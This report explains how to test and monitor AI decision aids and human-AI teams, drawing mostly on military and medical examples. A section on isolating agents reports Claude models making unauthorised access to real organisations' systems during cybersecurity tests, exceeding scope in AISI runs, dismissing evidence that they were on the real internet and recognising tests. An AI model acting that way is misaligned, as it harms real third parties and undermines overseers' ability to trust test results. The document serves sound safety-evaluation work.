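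The second experiment was about choosing weapons for targets. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. At about 300 solutions per problem, a crew member who spent 10 seconds checking each one would need 50 minutes for a single problem. The crew would have to discard most of the options unread, so how useful the tool was would depend on how well it ranked them.

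Some of the software's plans needed checking. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that it generated plans in about 8 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for people, but that not all of its plans were viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A person could supply that missing knowledge, at least until the developers gave the software weather data.

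Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment the best tool produced plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The gap in quality was also very large, but the conditions favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The winning tool's developers had reformatted all the briefing material so their software could read it. Generating plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

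The 97% is also the score of the best tool among several, so it probably overstates how well that tool would do next time. More importantly, the published figures compare software with people and don't show how many viable plans crews produced with the software. One participant described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. If crews had to finish the plans themselves, the comparison should include the time they spent on that.

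Later experiments have not yet filled this gap. DefenseScoop reported after a larger experiment in May 2026 that analysis was still under way, though early results again suggested faster decisions. In a DASH experiment with a joint Air Force and Space Force crew, researchers compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures. To measure how well crews and AI perform together, the Air Force could choose one tool in advance and give the same problems to the tool alone, to crews alone and to crews using the tool. Independent evaluators would then judge the finished plans without knowing which of the three had produced them.

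### Which findings have been repeated

The two meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations of the AI's advice made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested researchers give them less attention. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. The newer systems may give better explanations, but the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants.

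The same caution applies to the division of labour. Vaccaro and colleagues examined many characteristics of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If 20 characteristics made no difference, about one would still pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The link between dividing the work and beating the better member had a *p*-value of 0.031, so dividing the work is a promising idea to test but not yet a design rule.

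| Finding | How well it is established |
|---|---|
| People do better with AI than without it, on average | Repeated in two meta-analyses with more than 500 experiments |
| Teams fall short of their better member, on average | Repeated in both, though the newer estimate comes from 54 experiments |
| People gain more when the AI is stronger than they are | Repeated in both |
| Teams beat both members when people are stronger | Clear in 2024, but not in the newer experiments |
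| Teams do better on creative tasks than on decisions | One meta-analysis, with few creative tasks |
| Dividing the work helps | Suggestive results in the newer meta-analysis; MASAI is consistent with it |
| Wrong AI advice misleads users | Several trials, but the size of the effect varies between groups |
| Chatbots don't improve the public's medical decisions | One large trial, with models from 2024 |
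| AI reduces screening work without an appreciable rise in missed cancers | One large trial in one country |
| AI speeds up battle planning | Several experiments by one organisation, with few published details |

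## Testing for failures and successes nobody predicted

Most of the trials described so far measured mistakes that researchers had thought of in advance, such as a wrong label or a missed diagnosis. Testers can't write a test for a failure they haven't imagined, but they can search where surprises are most likely: in unusual combinations of conditions, just outside the system's limits, and at the points where work passes between a person and a machine.

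### Stating the operating conditions

The team first writes down the operating conditions, meaning the settings, inputs and users for which the system should work. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) groups the conditions a military system may meet into weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces, and estimates that they could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. The guidebook covers machines that act physically on their own, such as uncrewed aircraft, and excludes decision aids, but most of its methods for choosing what to test suit both.

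For the vehicle-labelling aid, the army unit might specify altitudes from 500 to 3,000 metres, visibility of at least 2 kilometres, and analysts who have completed the normal training. Testers must be able to measure each limit, because they could disagree about whether haze counts as "good weather". They can then report coverage, meaning which of the stated conditions they have tested. If 360 of 400 test images show clear daylight, 40 show dusk and none shows snow, the report should describe the aid as untested in snow, even if testers add another 400 daylight images.

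People also use equipment outside its stated conditions. Engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for static targets such as buildings, but its users worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that commanders may use a system in new situations where it doesn't work, or fail to use it in new situations where it would. Testers should therefore ask users what else they would be tempted to do with the system. For example, an analyst using the vehicle aid will probably try it on boats eventually.

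### Analysing hazards between person and machine

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that can arise even when no component breaks. The team first lists the losses it wants to avoid, such as an attack on a civilian lorry. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. Next it asks how each control action could be unsafe, and finally what could cause those unsafe actions. The table applies the four types of unsafe action to an analyst correcting the AI's labels.

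| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The analyst accepts "military" for a civilian lorry |
| Someone takes it when it causes harm | The analyst changes a right label to a wrong one |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The correction arrives after the commander has acted |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The correction stays on screen and attaches to the next vehicle in the same place |

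The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some handover procedures between the person and the AI were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control to the person might not have been safe. The case doesn't show how many of the 50 issues would have led to an accident. Another team might have found different issues, because the results depend on the skill of the people involved. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so the team has to judge separately which hazards to test first.

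In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a method that focuses on interactions between person and AI. A team using the method draws the activities of both, marks each point where they interact, and checks it against a general list of possible failures. The team then adapts the list to the job and traces the causes and effects of each failure.

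Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The example was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to speed up the landing of an aircraft with a fuel emergency. The AI might keep changing its recommended order, or the controller might need too long to understand it. After a few such experiences, the controller could start ignoring the AI, or follow it without understanding why. An accuracy test would miss these problems if the recommended orders were good. Testers could instead shift one aircraft's arrival time by a few seconds and count how often the whole order changes. The researchers illustrate their method but don't compare it with others, so it can suggest ideas for tests but isn't yet proven to find more hazards than other methods do.

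### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose the analysis identifies ten conditions that might affect the vehicle aid, each either present or absent. These can occur in 1,024 combinations (2^10). Testing each combination with 50 images, at 25 seconds per image, would take one analyst about 356 hours.

Combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) recommends, can greatly reduce this work. Its simplest form, pairwise testing, covers every pair of conditions in all four settings: both present, both absent, and each without the other. Ten conditions form 45 pairs with 180 settings in total, and six tests can cover them all.

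| Test | Conditions present |
|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | Dusk, haze, snow, camouflage |
| 3 | Dusk, high altitude, slanted view, slow network |
| 4 | Haze, high altitude, new analyst, busy radio |
| 5 | Snow, slanted view, new analyst, end of shift |
| 6 | Camouflage, slow network, busy radio, end of shift |

Dusk and a busy radio occur together in test 1, only dusk occurs in tests 2 and 3, only the busy radio in tests 4 and 6, and neither in test 5. The other 44 pairs of conditions also occur in all four combinations, because each condition appears in test 1 and in a different two of the remaining five tests.

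Each of the six tests uses multiple images under one set of conditions. With 50 images per test, the unit needs 300 images and about two hours of an analyst's time. It would need more analysts to learn how people in general perform, but would still have only six sets of conditions to arrange.

Pairwise testing finds a fault reliably only if one or two conditions are enough to cause it. If the aid fails at dusk in haze only when there is no snow on the ground, these six tests will miss the fault, because both tests with dusk and haze also include snow. Twelve well-chosen tests would cover every combination of settings for any three conditions. If the aid fails test 1, testers must remove conditions one at a time to find the cause. Designs of this kind don't test conditions that nobody listed.

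### Crossing the limits and breaking things

Testers should also test slightly beyond the stated conditions, because users will exceed them by accident. Larwood and colleagues call a system robust if its performance declines gradually near the edge of its design conditions or just outside them. Testers could compare two possible models for the vehicle aid, which has a limit of 3,000 metres, at several altitudes.

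| Altitude | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 metres | 85% | 86% |
| 3,000 metres | 84% | 85% |
| 3,100 metres | 82% | 58% |
| 3,300 metres | 78% | 52% |

Model B is slightly better within the limit, but a pilot who drifts 100 metres too high would make it almost useless. The unit could choose model A, or lower the limit for model B to leave a safety margin. The unit should also test whether analysts notice the decline in performance and whether any warning appears. Larwood and colleagues point out that a system may have difficulty detecting that it has reached its limit.

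Performance can also drop sharply well inside the stated limits. Software can search for such drops by running many simulated cases and concentrating on the regions where the model's output changes fastest. Testers then check those regions with real equipment. The Department of Defense guidebook cautions that the simulation must be realistic enough for this search. For example, a simulator that draws haze as a uniform grey layer won't reveal how patchy haze affects the model.

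Fault injection means deliberately making something go wrong. For the vehicle aid, testers could cut the network, delay the labels by ten seconds, leave old labels on a new picture, or make a label flicker between "military" and "civilian". For each fault, they record whether the software detects it, displays a message users understand, logs it, and recovers. They also record whether the analyst notices, what the analyst does next, and how many wrong labels the analyst accepts before the software recovers. A test without the analyst might show that the software restarts properly in 30 seconds, but not that the analyst would accept two old labels before the restart.

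Testers should leave some sessions unscripted. They might give two experienced analysts, a new recruit and a software engineer an afternoon with the aid, and ask them to finish a shift's work as fast as they can, using any shortcuts they would really use. One of them might discover that zooming in changes the label, which no script would have checked. The team should turn each discovery into a test it can repeat on later versions.

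If two groups test a system separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough idea of how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose one group finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second group found half of the faults the first group found, so it may have found about half of all faults, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the groups found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. This estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but some are hard for everyone to find, so the true number is probably higher.

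### How many trials without a failure

After testers have searched for failures and developers have fixed them, someone will usually ask how rare the remaining failures are. Suppose the unit wants evidence that old labels stay on a new picture in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability that *n* independent trials would all succeed would be 0.999 to the power of *n*, which first falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. So if the unit runs 2,995 independent trials without a failure, it can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

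This result requires 2,995 trials without a failure. A unit that planned to allow one failure would need about 4,740 trials to make the same claim. Even a good system, one that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 without a failure.

The claim holds only for the conditions the trials sampled, in the same proportions. If a tenth of the trials took place at dusk, the unit has about 300 failure-free trials at dusk, which show only that failures at dusk are rarer than about 1 in 100. If none took place in snow, the trials provide no direct evidence about snow. The trials must also be independent. Under two minutes of video contains 2,995 frames, but if the first frame is easy, most of the others will be too. And if the developers retrain the model after trial 2,000, the unit can't simply add the next 995 to the total.

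Testers can often run this many automated trials, but rarely this many with people. At ten minutes each, 2,995 emergency drills would take almost 500 hours, and repeated drills with the same operators would not be independent. Testers usually have to combine many automated trials of the software with far fewer trials with users, and accept a much less precise estimate for the users.

### Testing unexpected success

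A system can also do better than anyone planned, and the National Academies committee worried that the military might discard such systems for missing a narrow requirement. Success can also cause other problems, especially if it changes how people work.

The AI may be right when experts think it is wrong. Suppose a panel of experts labels 100 test images as military or civilian and gets 96 right. The AI gets 98 right, and its errors are on different images from the panel's. The AI and the panel then disagree on six images, so the AI scores only 94% against the panel's labels. Another AI that gave the same labels as the panel would score 100%, although only 96% would be right. Testers can avoid this by checking every disagreement against evidence that neither the panel nor the AI used, such as photographs from the ground.

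The unit also needs to know whether analysts would accept surprising advice that is right. Testers could show them 20 images on which the AI is right but most experts disagree, mixed with 20 on which its label is wrong but looks just as surprising. Analysts who accept 16 of the right labels and 5 of the wrong ones can tell the difference. If they accept 16 of each, encouraging them to trust the AI more would make things worse, because they can't tell which labels are right.

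Speed is another success that can overwhelm users. With the aid, an analyst can check 144 images an hour. If an improved AI delivers 200, the backlog grows by 56 images an hour, or the analyst starts to skim. Testers can raise the rate in steps while keeping the share of AI errors the same. Suppose an analyst catches 35% of the errors at 144 images an hour but only 10% at 300. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, the analyst misses about 14 wrong labels an hour at the slower rate and about 40 at the faster one. The unit can then cap the rate or add analysts. Testers should also check whether unchecked images wait in a queue or go straight to the people who act on them.

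An AI may score highly by exploiting a weakness in the test. If most military vehicles in the test images are on dirt tracks and most civilian ones are on paved roads, a model can score well by recognizing the road surface. To check for this, testers can cover the vehicles with a grey rectangle and run the model again. On a set with equal numbers of each type, accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it stays at 75%, the model is using the background to classify the images. For an AI agent, testers can set a task that has no legitimate solution, so that any success reveals an exploit or a mistake in the test. Anthropic added a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests in 2026.

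Finally, a long run of correct answers can lead users to stop checking. Matzen and colleagues found that people noticed fewer errors when their mock AI was very accurate. A short trial may end before users stop checking. An AI that is 99.8% accurate makes about one error in 500 images, which take an analyst about three and a half hours to check. To test the effect of a long run, the unit could show 30 analysts a wrong label after 20 correct ones, and another 30 the same wrong label after 500 correct ones. If 18 analysts in the first group catch the error and only 8 in the second do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

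Tiredness could still explain part of the difference, because the second group worked longer. A third group could label 500 images, including some that the AI has labeled wrongly, before seeing the same wrong label. If these analysts catch it about as often as the first group, tiredness is not the main cause, and occasional practice errors might keep people alert. The unit should run all of these tests in a simulator.

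### Isolating AI agents during tests

AI agents can affect the outside world during a test. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It also faulted the models for acting recklessly and tending to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet.

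Testers therefore need to test the isolation before they test the agent. From inside the environment, they can try to reach an outside address they control, and the attempt should fail. They should repeat this check after every change to the set-up and keep an independent record of network traffic. Reading the agents' transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs with internet access that included the fourth incident. Anthropic extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

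Giving agents internet access on purpose is also risky. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. Its own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its own internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

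Anthropic had not anticipated the four incidents in its pre-release tests. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. A pairwise design would have combined these two conditions, but only if someone had thought to list them.

Isolation makes a test safer but can make it less realistic, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Anthropic withheld the full results for one set of extreme scenarios because the model often said it was being tested, so its behaviour might not match what it would do in real situations.

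Recognising tests can bias an agent's results in either direction. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but it recognises four tests out of five. If it breaks the rule in only 2% of the tests it recognises, the test result will be 3.6%, which is too low. If it treats recognised tests as games without consequences and breaks the rule in 30% of them, the result will be 26%, which is too high.

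This makes it hard to judge whether newer models have improved. When Anthropic recreated the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. But the newer models did so only when they correctly stated that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

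Testers shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because a model claims to be in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for this claim. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, though it doesn't reliably indicate how often the problem would occur in real use.

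Testers can measure the effect of recognition by running the same task in several versions that differ only in how real they seem. Anthropic did something similar when it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Testers can run these versions in an isolated copy of a real workplace, with old emails and files, which makes the task realistic without connecting it to real people.

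### Fallbacks and taking over

No search finds every failure, so the system needs a safer fallback for when the AI goes wrong, such as returning to an earlier version, switching to a simpler program, stopping, or handing control to a person. One method, runtime assurance, uses a predictable program to monitor the AI and intervene when necessary.

Testers have to trigger the fallback and check that it works. They should also count false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects 48 of 50 injected faults but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal tasks. If real faults occur once in 10,000 tasks, users will see about 100 false alarms for each real one and may well start ignoring the alarms.

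A unit can fall back on manual work only if it has enough analysts with enough practice. An analyst can check 1,000 images with the vehicle aid in just under seven hours, but labelling them without it would take more than 11. If the unit raises each analyst's workload to 1,000 images because of the aid, it will not have enough staff when the aid fails. In a realistic test, evaluators would switch the aid off without warning halfway through a normal shift, then count how many images the analysts finish and how many they label correctly.

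When a person must take over from a moving machine, the first step is to work out how much time they have. If an uncrewed truck would hit an obstacle 20 seconds after its AI fails, the operator has to notice the failure, understand the situation, choose an action and carry it out within that time. Pressing the button that takes control is only part of this, because an operator who presses it after six seconds could still steer into a ditch.

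The operators should be in the state they would be in at work, perhaps two hours into a quiet shift and busy with the radio. Testers then cause a failure in the simulator without warning, and record when the operator notices, when they take control, and when the truck is safe. Some failures should trigger an alarm and others should be silent, because the AI may not detect its own mistake. Each operator's first surprise matters most, because after one failure they will be watching for the next. Testers should also include harmless but odd behaviour, such as the truck slowing for a shadow, to see whether operators take over unnecessarily.

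Suppose 40 operators each face one silent failure. Their average recovery time is 13 seconds, but six of them need more than 20. The average meets the limit, yet 15% of the operators would have crashed. With so few people tested, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. A requirement should therefore state what share of operators must recover in time. To show with 95% confidence that more than 95% would recover in time, the unit would need to test 59 operators once each, and all 59 would have to succeed. This is the same calculation that gave 2,995 trials for the rarer fault.

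If too many operators fail, the designers can give them more time by slowing the truck or triggering the alarm earlier. Training may also help, but the unit would have to test newly trained operators who haven't yet faced the surprise. If people still can't take over in time, the truck needs a fallback that doesn't depend on them, such as automatic braking. Testers must then check that stopping is safe, since the truck could stop on a railway crossing.

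## Deciding on release and testing again after each change

By the end of testing, the army unit has trial scores, fault logs and recovery times from several teams, and someone has to use them to decide whether to release the system. It can help to write an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it.

### Linking claims to tests

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pentagon programmes could build an assurance case. The main claim for every system is that it will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in use. Developers break this into narrower claims and write down beforehand what evidence each one needs and who will review it. They then test and improve the system until the reviewers accept the case.

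The vehicle-labelling aid failed its first trial because, where the AI was wrong, analysts were right on only 21 of 60 images. Suppose the developers now show each picture for three seconds before the label appears, which adds half an hour to a shift of 600 images. In a second trial on equally difficult images, analysts are right on 309 of the 340 images where the AI is right and 35 of the 60 where it is wrong. Their overall score is 86% again, but this time the aid meets both requirements. Its assurance case might include these claims:

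| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts gain at least 5 points from the aid | 86% with it, 80% without | The trial had no radio traffic or deadlines |
| The aid stays within the limit on misleading analysts | 35 of 60 correct where the AI was wrong; 34 needed | The true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 70% |
| Old labels rarely stay on a new picture | 2,995 automated trials without a failure | None of the trials took place in snow |
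| Analysts can finish a shift if the aid fails | Evaluators switched it off halfway through a shift | They tried this on only one shift |

The right-hand column is the most useful part for whoever makes the decision. A summary that reported only "all requirements met" would omit that the aid met the second requirement by a single image.

Assurance cases grew out of safety cases, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used for decades, and they can fail in the same way. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had already assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence against each claim, not just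 check that each has a supporting document.

Kapusta and colleagues let each organisation set its own pass marks, test methods and roles. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy lieutenant, describes a drawback of this freedom. The Air Force might certify an AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy might want to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case, because the services have no joint standard for what counts as enough evidence.

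The phrase "within its defined scope" means the case depends on its stated limits. For the vehicle aid, these would be the operating conditions the unit has already written down, plus no snow and the three-second delay switched on. Software should enforce a limit where it can, for example by hiding the labels above 3,000 metres, because a busy analyst is unlikely to remember a restriction on page 40 of a manual.

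### Accepting the remaining risk

A named person then has to accept the risks that remain after testing. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires a more senior person to accept larger risks, judged by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. Programme managers can accept low and medium risks, the executive above them can accept serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official can accept high risks. A representative of the users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

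A wrong label from the vehicle aid could contribute to an attack on civilians, so the unit's commander may not be senior enough to accept the risk. The signed record should include the version, the limits of use, the known weaknesses and the date the approval expires. Otherwise a later commander may assume the signature covers a different model or job.

The testers who supply the evidence should be independent of the developers, partly to guard against dishonesty but mainly to avoid repeating the developers' oversights. A developer who forgot to collect dusk pictures for training, for example, will probably forget them when choosing test pictures too. Independent testers should choose the test conditions, keep their own test images and report directly to the person who decides on release. They can start early and use the developers' data, as long as they can see all of it, including the failed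 runs.

### Monitoring the aid after release

Kapusta and colleagues recommend collecting feedback from operators and monitoring the algorithm's performance, the operating environment, and signs of data drift and accidents. For the vehicle aid, the unit could monitor the incoming pictures, the errors, how often analysts overrule the AI, and how well they work without it.

Changes in the pictures can give the earliest warning, because people can notice them without knowing the correct labels. If the share of dusk pictures rises from a tenth to a half in one week, the unit can investigate before it has counted any errors.

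To count errors, someone has to establish what the vehicles really were. Suppose an auditor picks 200 cases at random each week and checks them against later pictures or reports from the ground. At two minutes per case, this takes nearly seven hours. The sample must be random, because checking only cases that drew complaints would make the aid look worse than it is.

The expected score is 86%. By chance alone, weekly scores would vary around it with a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 / 200), or 2.45 percentage points. A common rule is to sound an alarm when a score is more than three standard errors below the expected value, here below 78.6%. If nothing has changed, the alarm would sound about once every seven years.

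However, this rule is slow to detect a real decline. Suppose the analysts' true accuracy falls to 80%, which is what they scored without the aid. Weekly scores would now vary around 80%, and only about one in three would fall below 78.6%. The unit would wait three weeks on average for an alarm, and there is a 20% chance that it would hear nothing for four weeks. Other rules catch the decline sooner, at a price:

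| Rule | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm at 80% | False alarms at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard errors, one week of audits | 78.6% | About 33% each week | About once in seven years |
| Two standard errors, one week of audits | 81.1% | About 67% each week | About three in two years |
| Three standard errors, last four weeks combined | 82.3% | About 95% after four weeks at 80% | Less than once in ten years |

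The two-standard-error rule seems the best choice for an aid that could contribute to an attack, since a false alarm about every eight months would only lead to an unnecessary investigation. The unit could also combine it with the four-week rule. All these figures assume that the baseline is 86%, but that figure comes from a trial with only 400 images. If the true figure was 84% all along, the three-standard-error rule would give a false alarm about once in 40 weeks.

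The auditor can also score the AI alone on the same 200 cases, with an alarm level of 77.4%. If analysts kept behaving as they did in the second trial, their score would fall to 80% only when the AI's accuracy had dropped from 85% to about 67%. At 67%, the AI's own alarm would almost certainly sound in the first week. Analysts who correct many of the AI's errors protect the people who rely on the labels, but they also hide the AI's decline from anyone who looks only at the final score.

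Neither alarm would detect analysts returning to the habits of the first trial, when they also scored 86% but corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. The unit therefore needs to track separately how often analysts are right when the AI is wrong. The weekly audit of 200 cases will include about 30 such cases, which is too few to judge, but four weeks would provide about 120. If the share of these that analysts label correctly fell from 58% to 35%, an alarm set at three standard errors would almost certainly sound.

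The rate at which analysts overrule the AI is easier to collect, since the software can log every case. In the second trial, analysts overruled 66 of 400 labels, or 16.5%. If the rate falls to 8% after three months, the AI may have improved or the analysts may have stopped checking its labels, and the audit can show which. Managers shouldn't set a target for overrides, because analysts could meet it by rejecting labels at random.

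### Whether users keep their skills

An aid can also change how well people work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

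Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Loss of skill is one possible explanation, but the study can't establish it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it for the whole period, so anything else that changed at the same time could have lowered the detection rate. Workload was one such change. The centres carried out 795 of the study's examinations before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including 734 with AI. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the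 detection rate was only about 25%, lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier, which suggests that something other than lost skill contributed. The study also can't show whether the effect lasts or would occur elsewhere.

Even so, the result is a good reason to measure unaided skill after release. The army unit could ask its 12 analysts to label 50 stored images without the aid every month. The margin of error for a change between two sessions would be more than 5 points, so the unit would need to combine several sessions to detect a smaller loss. Practice without the aid may also help analysts keep the skills they will need when it fails.

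### Setting retest triggers

A retest trigger is a change or observation that obliges the system's owner to test again. The owner should agree on the triggers before release, when nobody yet has a deadline that depends on skipping a test. Kapusta and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies a risk that nobody had anticipated. The army unit would need more specific rules, such as these:

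| Trigger | What testers do |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run it on the withheld images; hold a user trial if more than 2% of labels change |
| New screen or instructions | Hold a user trial, even if the model is the same |
| New users, such as another unit | Measure a sample of them with and without the aid |
| New task, such as labelling boats | Write a new requirement, measure a new baseline and hold a full trial |
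| New conditions, such as snow | Test the model and the analysts in those conditions before extending the limits |
| An alarm or a serious incident | Restrict use, find the cause and repeat the tests that should have caught it |
| Six months without a retest | Review the whole assurance case |

The share of labels that a new model changes determines whether it triggers another test, because two versions with similar accuracy can label many images differently. Suppose the old version is right on 340 of 400 images and the new one on 352. The new version might correct 36 of the old errors and make 24 new ones, which would change 60 labels, or 15%. If most of the new errors are civilian vehicles labelled as military, the new version could be more dangerous despite its higher accuracy.

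Experienced users can also miss new errors. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse if it fails in cases where users had learned to trust the earlier version. An analyst who knows that the aid often makes errors on camouflaged trucks will check them carefully, but this habit won't help if the new version makes errors on trailers instead.

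The six-month review is meant to catch changes that nobody declares. It matters most for AI agents, whose stored memory can change their behaviour while the version number stays the same. The 2% and six-month figures are examples, and each unit would have to choose its own. Analysts would face a trial after every trivial update if the threshold were too low, and trials would rarely be triggered if it were too high.

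### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Medical regulators can formally agree on such rules beforehand. Normally a manufacturer needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would be impractical for a model that improves with each batch of data. A December 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

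The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan contain three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control those risks.

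Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures on X-rays from two brands of scanner. Its plan could let the company add a third brand after retraining if the software finds at least 90% of fractures on 500 new X-rays from that brand and does no worse on the first two. If the software finds only 88%, the company can't release the update under the plan. Adding tumour detection would need a new application, because a plan must keep the device within its intended use.

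The method works best for changes that a company can foresee and test with numbers. It is less suited to buyers of general-purpose chatbots, because the supplier may replace the whole model without explaining what has changed. An approved plan also does not guarantee a new trial with users. If its protocol covers only the model's accuracy, the company could release an update that finds more fractures but also leads doctors to accept more false detections.

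### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In its memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War set a much faster pace. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the CDAO to get the latest AI models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memo lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", along with data sharing, security authorisation, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Duties found only in DoD Manual 5000.101 are department policy, so the board could presumably waive some of them.

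Hegseth's main reason in the memo is competition. He describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also argues that models are improving so quickly that the department can't work with ones that are months or years old. His third reason is that the military will learn faster by giving AI to operators, collecting their feedback within days and updating it. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer defended a similar position in September, calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to calls for a slowdown in AI development.

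Delaying a better version leads to errors that could have been avoided. If a new version of the vehicle aid would cut the share of wrong labels from 14% to 10%, a unit that labels 600 images a day makes 720 avoidable errors during a 30-day wait. But if the new version raises the share to 18% and the unit adopts it untested, it makes 720 additional errors in the same time. Monitoring is a poor substitute for a test here, because with a true accuracy of 82%, the three-standard-error alarm would sound in only about one week in eight.

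The memo gives no figures for its comparison of risks, and which risk is greater probably depends on the job. A soldier who uses a chatbot to draft a travel form will usually notice a mistake, and the mistake does little harm. For an AI that helps to choose targets, one error could do more harm than a month's delay. The argument about learning from operators is stronger, because operators use the system in realistic conditions that laboratory trials lack. But their feedback shows whether an aid works only if someone also records the right answers and a baseline. The memo calls for metrics on usage and mission impact, and says that these will largely determine future funding. Heavy use alone is weak evidence that an aid works, since analysts who accept every label also use it constantly.

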